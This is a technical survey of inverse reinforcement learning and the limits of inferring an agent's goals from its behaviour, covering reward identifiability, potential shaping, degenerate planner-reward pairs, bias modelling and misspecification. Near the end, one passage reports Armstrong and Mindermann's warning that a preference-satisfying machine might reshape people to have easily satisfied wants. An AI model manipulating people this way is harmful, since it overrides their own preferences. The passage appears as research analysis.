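Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a margin for a different purpose, which was to perform as well as an expert. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum $w\cdot\phi(s)$ of known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the kerb. Let $\mu$ be the discounted total of each feature that a policy can expect to collect, so that the policy's expected reward is $w\cdot\mu$. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) set out the procedure. At each round, the learner finds the weights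 that maximise $t$ subject to

$$w\cdot\mu_{\text{expert}} \ge w\cdot\mu_j + t \quad\text{for every policy } j \text{ found so far},$$

with the length of $w$ limited. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the list and repeats until the margin is small. A policy that collects the same features as the expert earns the same reward whatever the true weights are. This is why Abbeel and Ng could guarantee performance close to the expert's even though their method may never recover the expert's reward.

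In 2007, Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed keeping all the candidate rewards and giving each a probability. Their rule combines Bayes' theorem with Boltzmann rationality:

$$P(R\mid D)\;\propto\; P(R)\prod_t \frac{\exp(\beta\,Q_R(s_t,a_t))}{\sum_a \exp(\beta\,Q_R(s_t,a))}.$$

$D$ is the record of states and actions, and $Q_R(s,a)$ is the expected total reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. Suppose the observer considers three possibilities equally likely: pressing left is worth one point more than pressing right, it is worth one point less, or the agent is indifferent. With $\beta=3$, the agent would press left 95%, 5% and 50% of the time, respectively. After ten left presses in a row, the first possibility has a probability of over 99%.

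Assuming some noise in the agent's choices makes the data more informative. An indifferent agent is unlikely to press left ten times in a row, so zero reward no longer fits the behavior perfectly.

Brian Ziebart and colleagues reached a similar model in 2008 from the principle of maximum entropy. Many distributions of behaviour would produce the average features in the record. Their rule picks the most random of these, so that it builds in no regularity the data do not require. When actions have certain outcomes, this makes the probability of a whole sequence $\tau$ of states and actions

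$$P(\tau)\propto \exp\Big(\sum_t R(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, argue that many methods built on this formula tacitly treat the agent as short-sighted, choosing actions by their immediate reward. Later versions avoid this by supposing that the agent maximises its discounted reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. The bonus is $1/\beta$ times the entropy of its policy in each state. The best policy is then

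$$\pi(a\mid s)=\exp\big(\beta\,[Q(s,a)-V(s)]\big),$$

with $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ and $V(s)=\frac1\beta\log\sum_a \exp(\beta\,Q(s,a))$. This is Boltzmann rationality for an agent that allows for its own future randomness, whereas Ramachandran and Amir's agent evaluates each action as if it would make no mistakes later.

These methods work at large scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model of travellers' route preferences that Google researchers fitted to 110 million trips. The model has 360 million parameters and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

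### The same model in economics

Economists had been using this model since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. In 1987 John Rust modelled when a bus company's maintenance manager replaced engines. The manager's choices varied even when the mileage and other recorded conditions were the same, so comparing the cost of a new engine with the risk of a breakdown under those conditions could not fully explain them. Rust supposed that the manager also saw things that were missing from the data. In his model, each action has a reward $r(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$, where $\varepsilon(a)$ is a random shock that the agent sees and the observer does not.

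If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, the action probabilities are the same as in the maximum-entropy model. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two models are equivalent when the shocks average zero and their scale matches the size of the entropy bonus. An observer therefore could not distinguish the two models from any record of states and actions.

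The inferred rewards are the same under both models, but the models describe different agents. Rust's manager always picks the best action and looks erratic only to someone who lacks his information, whereas the maximum-entropy agent randomises. If an agent presses right one time in twenty, Rust's model implies that right was the best action each of those times. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own policies, and private information is the more natural explanation for a human manager's behaviour. The maximum-entropy description may be closer to the mechanism of a program that draws its actions from a probability distribution.

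### What a policy leaves open

Suppose the observer knows the dynamics, the discount rate and the decision rule, including $\beta$, and has watched long enough to know the exact probability of every action in every state. Cao and colleagues show that the rewards consistent with all this are exactly those of the form

$$r(s,a)=\tfrac1\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

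where $v$ can be any function of the state. Counting makes the result less surprising. With three rooms and two buttons there are six unknown rewards, but only three probabilities to observe, one for each room, so three numbers remain free. The difference between any two rewards in this family is a potential-shaping term, and the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar had proved the equivalent result for dynamic discrete choice in 2002. Under these assumptions, then, behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and no further.

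Suppose the agent gets 1 point for entering room L and nothing afterwards. We then add the shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, where the potential $\Phi$ is 5 in L and 0 elsewhere.

| Step | Original reward | Added term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering L | 1 | $0.9\times5-0=4.5$ | 5.5 |
| Each later step in L | 0 | $0.9\times5-5=-0.5$ | $-0.5$ |

The later losses add up to $-0.5\times(0.9+0.81+\dots)=-4.5$, so the discounted total is still 1. An agent with the new reward acts identically to one with the original reward, but it seems to get a thrill on arrival and then a long period of mild regret, while the other seems to get a small pleasure and then feel nothing.

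Setting $v$ to zero in the formula gives $r(s,a)=\frac1\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which rewards the agent for doing whatever it usually does. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses this reward as a starting point for calculating others, because it always fits. Any policy that gives every action some chance therefore maximises some reward, so data from one environment cannot contradict the model unless the observer restricts the reward. Without such a restriction, finding a reward that fits is no evidence that the agent has a goal. Revealed preference theory differs in this respect, because a shopper's purchases can violate GARP, its consistency test.

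### Swapping the doors

Potential shaping can also change what the agent seems to want. Suppose its only reward is 9 points for pressing left in the start room. If we set the potential in L to $-10$, pressing left gives $9-0.9\times10=0$, and each later step in L gives $-9+10=1$. The discounted total is still 9, but all the reward now comes from being in L. The first reward function describes an agent that wants to press left, and the second one that wants to reach L. The two agents behave identically as long as the left button leads to L.

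If the doors are swapped so that the left button leads to R, an agent that wants to press left still presses left, while one that wants to reach L presses right. Potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged only if the observer recalculates the added terms for the new dynamics, but an observer predicting behaviour in the new environment reuses the old rewards unchanged.

Economists usually want predictions of this sort. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied too little for past data to show directly how people would respond to a much lower one, so researchers inferred car owners' preferences and used them to simulate the response.

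An observer who has seen only one environment can resolve the ambiguity by Magnac and Thesmar's method, which is to choose an "anchor" action in each state and assume that its reward is known, often zero. In the button example, suppose the right button has zero reward in every room. The buttons in L do nothing, so the agent presses them equally often, and the left one must have zero reward there too. All the reward must then come from pressing left in the start room, which means that the agent wants to press left.

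We can also assume that rewards depend only on the state. Pressing a button then has no reward of its own, so the agent must want to be in L. Both assumptions are standard and fit the behaviour perfectly, but they lead to opposite predictions for the swapped doors.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because every policy can be fitted by some reward that meets it. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because predictions for a new environment can be wrong if the anchor's true reward differs from the assumed one. Kang's point holds for describing behaviour in the environment where it was observed. Rawat and Rust's warning matters more for attributing preferences, since the choice of anchor can change which ones the observer infers.

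More elaborate algorithms also assume a decision rule. Adversarial IRL trains a network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from a learner's, and is designed to split that network's score into a reward and a potential. Kang shows that one can recover only the probabilities of the expert's actions from the score. Turning the score into a reward requires that rewards depend only on the state, that actions have deterministic outcomes, that the states are suitably connected, and that training converges exactly.

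### Several environments or discount rates

The observer can collect more data instead of assuming the answer. Watching the agent after the doors have been swapped distinguishes the two goals directly. Comparing agents with different discount rates can also distinguish them. Suppose a second agent has the same reward but a discount rate of 0.5, and that $\beta=1$ for both. If the reward is 1 point per step in L, pressing left is worth 9 to the first agent and only $0.5+0.25+\dots=1$ to the second, so the first presses left 99.99% of the time and the second 73%. If the reward is 9 points for pressing left, both press left 99.99% of the time. This comparison relies on noise in the agents' choices, because two agents that always took the best action would both press left every time, whichever reward they had.

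Cao and colleagues give a general condition for two settings with dynamics $P,\tilde P$ and discount rates $\gamma,\tilde\gamma$. They call the pair value-distinguishing if

$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')$$

can hold for every state and action only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second change the reward in the same way, the observer cannot detect the change in either. When the condition holds, either no single reward fits both policies or the reward is determined up to an added constant. The first outcome is useful in its own right, because it shows that one of the observer's assumptions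 is false.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run. For actions $a_1,\dots,a_k$ and a set of $|S|$ states, the reward is determined up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1.$$

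The rank is the number of independent equations that the two policies provide. If only the discount rate differs, the condition is that the matrices $P_{a_1}-P_{a_2},\dots,P_{a_1}-P_{a_k}$, stacked vertically, have rank $|S|-1$. The test requires accurate estimates of the transition probabilities, because a small error in one can change the rank.

By this test, swapping the doors is not quite enough, because with three rooms the rank should be 5 and it is only 4. The two environments show whether the agent wants to reach L or to press left, but not how much it likes the start room, since it always begins there, has to leave at once and can never return. A third environment, in which the right button leaves the agent where it is, would supply the missing equation.

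Some preferences cannot be inferred from an agent's behavior, no matter how many environments we observe it in. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never fully identifiable if the state includes something that changes without being affected by the agent or the rest of the state, such as the weather or stock prices. An agent might love sunshine for its own sake, but if nothing it does can bring more sunshine, its choices will not show this.

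Amin and Singh ask how much an observer could learn about an agent's rewards with complete control over the environment's dynamics. They assume that rewards depend only on the state and that the agent always acts optimally. First, the observer pairs up the states and lets the agent stay in one or move to the other. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar series of rounds finds the worst. The observer then offers the agent a choice between staying in some other state and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. Ramsey built his scale of utility in much the same way. The number of environments needed grows only as $\log(d/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error. Unless the agent has no preferences, the result is unique except for its scale and zero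 point.

Amin and Singh acknowledge that nobody has that much control over a real environment. They also simulated an agent in a 10-by-10 maze where the observer could only move walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The best estimate from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 points on at least one square.

### Acting on a partly known reward

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that all the rewards that fit a policy give the same difference in value between any two policies, if the dynamics and the discount rate stay the same. An observer who cannot run more experiments can therefore use any of these rewards to compare policies in the original environment.

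For other purposes, the same work generalises the anchor by having the observer fix the average reward in each state under some reference behaviour. The observer can sometimes measure this average using evidence other than the choices, instead of setting it by convention. In medicine, for example, records of how patients fared under standard care could supply it, if the recorded outcomes are what the doctors were trying to improve.

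Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, consider what to do when the rewards that fit disagree about the best action. Most existing methods pick one of them arbitrarily and proceed as if it were correct. Lazzati and Metelli instead recommend the choice with the smallest worst-case loss,

$$x^*=\arg\min_{x}\max_{r\in\mathcal R} L(r,x),$$

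where $\mathcal R$ is the set of rewards that fit and $L(r,x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ if $r$ is the true reward.

Suppose an assistant has to press a button for the agent after the doors have been swapped, and considers only the two rewards from the swapped-doors example. Pressing the wrong button loses 9 points. Choosing by a fair coin toss has an expected loss of 4.5 under both rewards, which is the lowest worst-case expected loss the assistant can achieve. Lazzati and Metelli use this value to measure how uninformative the data are for the task. It would be zero if the doors had not been swapped, because pressing left would then be best under both rewards.

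A worst-case rule suits an observer who has no idea which reward is more likely. An observer who thinks the agent is much more likely to care about rooms than about buttons would do better on average by pressing right. That judgement has to come from knowledge about agents of this kind, because the policy supports both rewards equally.

### What the observer has to assume

All these results rely on assumptions that go beyond the ideal model of rationality:

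- The observer's list of states includes everything the agent responds to. If the agent presses left only when a lamp is lit and the observer does not record the lamp, its behaviour will look like noise.
- The observer knows the dynamics, or has enough data to estimate them.
- The agent's beliefs about the dynamics are correct, an assumption economists call rational expectations. An agent that wants to reach L but has not noticed that the doors were swapped will press left, and the observer will wrongly conclude that it likes the left button.
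- The agent discounts later rewards at a constant rate that the observer knows.
- Departures from the best action follow a known pattern, such as Boltzmann noise with a known $\beta$. Rawat and Rust admit that economists adopted the usual assumptions about shocks, including their independence from one step to the next, largely to keep the calculations manageable. Systematic errors require a different approach, in which the observer infers the planner (the map from rewards to policies) as well as the reward.

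Dropping even some of these assumptions makes the problem much harder. If the observer in the button example knows neither the agent's beliefs nor its discount rate, they have to infer 19 unknown numbers (six rewards, twelve probabilities and the discount rate) from a policy that still provides only three.

Recent work recovers some of these quantities by fixing others. Rawat and Rust cite a 2020 proof by Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord that choices can reveal the discount rate if beliefs are correct and the rewards meet certain restrictions. They also cite a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues that observing experts with different planning horizons can reveal both the rewards and the discount rates.

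Beliefs can also be inferred when the reward is not in doubt. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues (2025) on professional tennis players, who choose where to aim each serve. The researchers assumed a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and restricted the form that the players' beliefs could take. They could then infer from the serves how the players believed each direction affected their chances of winning. The method depends on being sure that the server wants to win. Making the same assumption about WorstFish, the chess bot that plays the worst move it can find, would lead to the false conclusion that the bot is trying to win but has badly mistaken beliefs about which moves help.

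## Inferring goals and reasoning errors together

When an agent's errors are systematic, an observer has to infer its planner as well as its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann model the planner as a function $p$ from rewards to policies that represents all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner-reward pair $(p,R)$ fits an agent with policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$.

A chess program that always loses fits more than one pair of reward and planner. It could have a reward for losing and a planner that picks the moves with the highest expected reward, or a reward for winning and a planner that picks the moves with the lowest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the program would do in every possible position, so watching more games cannot help the observer choose between the pairs.

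### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem states that every reward is compatible with every policy. It holds because, for any policy $\pi$, the planner $p$ can be defined to return $\pi$ whatever the reward. The losing program could therefore value winning, losing or keeping its bishops, if its planner's output does not depend on what the program values.

This is a worse problem than potential shaping, which an observer can often detect by watching the agent in other environments. A planner that ignores the reward can return whatever the agent does in those environments too. Bayes' theorem does not help by itself either. To work out how likely the behaviour is under a given reward, the observer has to average over planners,

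$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_p P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p),$$

and the behaviour does not supply the prior $P(p)$. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as an instance of David Hume's point that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be.

Acting on the wrong interpretation can lead to a bad result. Suppose an assistant takes over the program's games and can bring about any result. If the program wants to win, a win is worth 1 and a loss $-1$. If it wants to lose, these values are reversed. A draw is worth 0 either way. An assistant that wins every game may fall 2 points per game short of the best result, while one that draws every game falls 1 point per game short whatever the program wants. No other plan has a smaller worst-case shortfall.

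A theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 generalises this. Let $\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)$, the regret, be the gap between the best expected total under $R$ and the total that $\pi$ earns. Then for any policy $\pi$,

$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\pi',R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R).$$

The argument uses the reward $R$ with the largest gap $D$ between its best and worst policies. Reversing the sign of $R$ swaps the best and worst policies, so any policy's regrets under $R$ and $-R$ add up to $D$, and at least one of them is $D/2$ or more. Since both rewards fit the agent's behaviour, an observer who makes no assumptions about the agent's planner cannot rule out a regret of that size.

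### Three degenerate pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not exclude a planner that ignores its input. They construct three pairs that fit any policy, which they call degenerate. For the losing chess program, the pairs are as follows:

| Planner | Reward | What the program is like |
|---|---|---|
| Plays the program's usual move, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and plays by rote |
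| Picks the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for its usual move, 0 for any other | Wants only to play the moves it plays |
| Picks the move with the lowest immediate reward | $-1$ for its usual move, 0 for any other | Hates the moves it plays and always picks what it hates |

None of these interpretations mentions winning or losing, so none would help anyone who wanted to do the program a favour.

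Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Anyone who has a pair $(p,R)$ that fits can obtain the policy by applying $p$ to $R$, which takes only a short extra instruction. Anyone who has the policy can write down a degenerate pair in a few more lines. For the rote player $p_\pi$ with zero reward, this gives

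$$K(p_\pi,0)\;\le\;K(\pi)+c_1\;\le\;K(p,R)+c_1+c_2,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the lengths of the extra instructions. The rote player is therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits, and the same reasoning covers the other two. The constants depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible interpretation of a person has the code "0" and every other interpretation is enormously long, so the result holds only for languages that express these basic operations briefly.

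Other measures of simplicity do not avoid the problem. A penalty for slow programs would count against the second pair if its planner had to check every legal move against the program's usual one, but the planner can include a shortcut that recognises this kind of reward and plays the usual move directly. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone favours the rote player, while limiting that of the planner alone favours the second pair. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex does not help either, because a program that plays White by rote and Black to earn a reward for its usual moves would divide the complexity between them.

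### The sign of a preference

Degenerate pairs are so strange that an observer might refuse to consider them. The reverse of a sensible pair is harder to rule out. Define the planner $-p$ by $-p(R)=p(-R)$. Then $-p(-R)=p(R)=\pi$, so $(-p,-R)$ fits whenever $(p,R)$ does, and writing it takes only two extra minus signs. For the losing program, these pairs are the two interpretations we started with: it wants to lose and picks the best moves for that, or it wants to win and picks the worst.

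Two explanations that are "about as simple" can still have very different probabilities, because a standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit. Ten extra bits would make one interpretation about a thousand times less likely than the other. But the two descriptions of the losing program are equally long in a language that has both "max" and "min" as basic commands, while the wish to lose has the shorter description in a language that has only "max". The observer's conclusion would therefore depend on which commands the language's designer made basic.

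The same ambiguity can arise in ordinary life. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only one possible pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the odds, that Bob's hand is weaker. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him with a big win, and think, based on his manner, that he has the winning cards. Calling is rational in both cases, even though the two rewards are exact opposites in this hand. Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would help, but only if we assume that she then acts rationally on her preferences.

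### Is the sensible interpretation more complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that simplicity misleads an observer also requires the sensible interpretation of a person to be more complex than the degenerate ones. They conjecture that it is and give three arguments.

A sensible interpretation contains a lot of detail about errors. In a well-known experiment, people who had just thought about the last digits of their social security number let those digits influence what they would pay for goods. An interpretation has to include how large this effect is and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, because under the first two the agent never makes a mistake, and under the third it makes the worst possible one every time.

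People also judge errors differently even when the behaviour is the same. American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour differently. People disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour, without success.

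These arguments show that the sensible interpretation is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the shortest description of the behaviour. A table of WorstFish's move in every position would be astronomically long, so the shortest description of its play is probably close to its code, which consists of a strong engine and an instruction to choose the move the engine rates lowest. The rote player has to contain that description plus a wrapper that ignores the reward. If the shortest description of human behaviour is also close to what produces it, and that is something like goals and imperfect reasoning, then the sensible interpretation could be the simplest one. The detail about errors would add no complexity, because it is part of what generates the behaviour.

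A further objection is that the argument would work equally well against physics. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, but degenerate ways of dividing the two would account for the same events. The initial conditions could be an empty void, with a single law that lists everything that happens, or they could be the whole history, with laws that do nothing. The true laws are complicated, and physicists have not finished finding them, but few people conclude that simplicity is a bad guide to physics.

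In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could distinguish this theory from general relativity, but this does no harm, because engineers would get the same answers from either. Two interpretations of a person can also make identical predictions, but a machine can act very differently depending on which one it uses. A commenter on the post imagines one machine that infers that people drink coffee only because of some limitation and would rather not, and another that infers that people want heroin and avoid it by mistake.

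The contrast is not quite as sharp as this suggests. Physicists also want to know what would have happened if things had started differently, and they can't learn that from a law that merely lists events. But they can often run an experiment again with a different start. The corresponding question about an agent is what it would do if it stopped making mistakes, and nobody can test this without first deciding which of its habits are mistakes. There is also less reason to expect a clean division between an agent's reward and its reasoning than between physical laws and starting conditions. The laws of physics seem to stay the same whatever the starting conditions, but a person may not have a fixed reward that would survive an improvement in their reasoning.

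So the claim that simplicity favours degenerate pairs over sensible ones remains unproven, and it is probably false for a program like WorstFish. The theorem that every reward fits every policy still holds, as does the point about signs. Even if simplicity excluded every degenerate pair, an observer would still need a normative assumption, though perhaps a very small one, to determine which result WorstFish prefers.

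### Listing the biases in advance

One such assumption is that the agent's errors belong to a known list. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) considers false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to overvalue near-term rewards. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of a reward $d$ days away by $1+kd$. With $k=1$, \$110 in 31 days is worth \$3.44 now and \$100 in 30 days is worth \$3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, the \$100 is available immediately and the \$110 due the next day is worth only \$55, so the person now prefers the \$100.

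A person with this bias may or may not predict its effect on their later choices. Suppose someone prefers a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop but finds doughnuts hard to resist up close. A naive walker takes the shortest route to the café, passes the doughnut shop and gives in. A sophisticated walker predicts this and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Evans and colleagues wrote a program that considers many combinations of tastes, beliefs, noise, discounting and foresight, calculates how likely each is to produce the observed walks, and applies Bayes' theorem.

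In one experiment, the walker went to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once, taking the long route to the café. The program assigned a probability of 0.59 to the walker preferring the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the trip to the café as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought the walker preferred the café. That is too close to an even split to show which answer people favour, but most would have answered "doughnuts" if they had simply counted visits.

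The long route can be explained differently if we change our assumptions about what the walker knows. It also passes a noodle shop, which is closed. If the walker might not have known this, they may have set out for noodles and settled for the café. When Evans and colleagues left open what the walker knew, people attributed the trips to false beliefs or plain preferences more often than to temptation.

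This method can go badly wrong if the list omits the real error. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work. A program that accounted for only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

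### Learning the errors from known goals

Shah and colleagues instead tried to learn the planner from data, using a neural network to represent it. They assumed that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions. In one version, the observer knows the agent's reward in some of the tasks, learns the planner from those, and then uses it to infer the reward in the rest. In the other, the observer knows none of the rewards but assumes that the agent is close to optimal. The network therefore starts out imitating a perfect agent, and training then adjusts the network and the rewards together to match the agent's behaviour.

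They tested this on simulated agents moving around small grids. Some agents were optimal, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, with and without random noise. They scored each inferred reward by how much of the agent's actual reward someone would collect for it by acting on that inference, as a percentage of the maximum.

| What the observer assumes | Average score |
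|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| The agent is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Some of the agent's rewards are known | 89.5% |
| The planner is close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Nothing about the planner at the start | 2.6% |

The last row comes close to demonstrating Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in practice. Its method differed from the one above it only in skipping the initial training on perfect agents. The rewards it found were nearly useless, but on new grids it predicted 72.4% of an optimal agent's moves, against 63.6% for the version that started near optimality. An observer who chose between the two methods by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one that had learned almost nothing about what the agent wanted.

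Learning the planner could also reduce accuracy. For an optimal agent without noise, an exact calculation of the best plan scored 98.1%, while the network trained on known rewards scored 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. But this depended on how the agent chose its moves, since the exact method's score fell to 8.7% when the same agent chose with Boltzmann noise.

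In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) avoid this drawback by leaving out the planner. They train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples labelled with the rewards behind them. On Shah and colleagues' grids, the network matched or beat the planner learned from known rewards for every kind of agent and came close to the maximum score.

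The method can infer rewards from behaviour that is not an attempt at the task. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and place it somewhere, but the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching towards the goal. A policy trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for a policy trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress. The network also worked when demonstrators always reached for the wrong place, as long as the error was systematic enough to reverse. With enough labelled examples, this method could therefore learn that a certain kind of chess program tries to win by playing the worst moves.

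Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a suitable network, the method does as well as the demonstrations allow. The proof assumes that behaviour in use comes from the same distribution as behaviour in training. The failures they saw came mostly from gaps in the training data, which sometimes left the inferred reward with loopholes that a policy could exploit.

The labels also need a source. In a simulation, the programmer sets the reward, so the correct label is not in dispute. Labelling chess programs would be harder. If an author meant a program to win but it loses because of a reversed comparison in the code, we could label it "wants to win" based on the author's intention or "wants to lose" based on what the code maximises. A network trained on our labels would apply whichever convention we chose to new programs, so we would be making the normative assumption when we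 chose the labels.

### What people count as an error

The same theorem applies when people interpret each other, yet they often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour alone, and suggest finding a minimal set of these to build into machines. Evans and colleagues had already used human judgement as a standard when they compared their program's explanations with people's. Human judgement is a reasonable standard for everyday behaviour, such as a detour round a doughnut shop, but it is less reliable where people disagree, as they do over the Allais paradox, or where the agent is a kind of system nobody has much experience interpreting.

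The preferences we infer also depend on what we count as interference. Suppose a hacker reverses a comparison in a winning chess program halfway through a tournament. The program may now want to lose, or it may still want to win but have a damaged planner. Both interpretations fit every game. Armstrong and Mindermann raise the same question about advertising, drugs and brain surgery that change what a person does. They warn that a machine built to satisfy people's preferences might gain by changing those people to have easily satisfied wants, if it assigned even a small probability to the new behaviour revealing what they really wanted.

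### How much a wrong error model matters

Any of these assumptions may be wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which mistakes about the decision rule still let an observer infer a reward with the right consequences. An observer who assumes perfect optimality must be exactly right about the decision rule. One who assumes Boltzmann rationality will still identify the best policies correctly if the agent takes the best action most often and has some chance of taking every other action. But to rank all policies correctly, this observer can be wrong only about the amount of noise, $\beta$. If WorstFish wants to win but has a reversed comparison, it takes its best action least often, so this observer would conclude that it wants to lose.

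None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount rate or wrong beliefs about how actions lead to outcomes. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that even a small error of this kind can have a large effect, although Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2022 that the effect would be small. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies identically. However small the error in the discount rate, the standard models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which Skalse and Abate describe the two rewards as nearly orthogonal.

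The earlier agent with buttons for rooms L and R shows how this happens. Suppose it gets 1 point for entering L, where it then stays, and nothing otherwise. Its discount rate is 0.9, but the observer thinks it is 0.89. Consider a different reward that gives 45.5 points for entering L and takes away 5.5 points at every later step. At a discount rate of 0.89, this reward adds up to 1 point, so it fits the agent's behaviour as well as the true reward does. At the real rate of 0.9 it adds up to $-4$, and an assistant that used this reward would send the agent to R.

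An observer who preferred small or simple rewards would never have chosen this reward. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may remove such cases if the true reward is still allowed. Their result rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show that large errors are typical.

Small errors in measuring behaviour can also reverse the inferred preference. A noisy chess program that barely prefers winning and one that barely prefers losing both play almost at random, so slightly misjudging how often a program makes each move can make one look like the other.

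Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also prove a negative result: when actions are continuous, an agent can behave almost exactly as the observer's model predicts and still lead the observer to a very wrong reward. But their proof uses an artificial agent whose behaviour departs from the model at precisely the actions in the record. For better-behaved agents, they prove that

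$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big].$$

The left side is the expected squared error in the numbers $\theta$ that describe the reward. The right side measures how much the agent's real behaviour $\pi^*$ differs on average from the assumed behaviour $\tilde\pi$, and $c$ depends on how smoothly behaviour responds to the reward. Improving the model of the agent therefore lowers the upper bound on the error. The bound holds under strong log-concavity, which roughly means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes that action more attractive. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates this condition.

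Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Estimates of the pad's position improved as the researchers made the assumed model more like the players' real behaviour.

The disagreement with Skalse and Abate comes largely from different assumptions about how much the observer already knows. In the Lunar Lander test, the observer assumed that the players wanted to land on the pad, and had to infer only the pad's horizontal position. Skalse and Abate allow any reward. They also object that Hong and colleagues' measure of error can be small for two rewards with opposite consequences, such as one that gives 0.01 points for winning and another that gives 0.01 for losing. Both results can be right, because a roughly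 correct error model is often good enough to fill in a detail of a goal whose general form is known, but is much less reliable for finding out what kind of goal an agent has.

If the observer has the right error model, an agent's mistakes can make its preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), an agent stands near a hole, with prizes of different sizes in two directions. A rational agent moves away from the hole whatever the prizes are worth, so the observer learns nothing about them from its path. An overoptimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger prize, so the observer can infer which prize is larger.

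### Demonstrators with known limits

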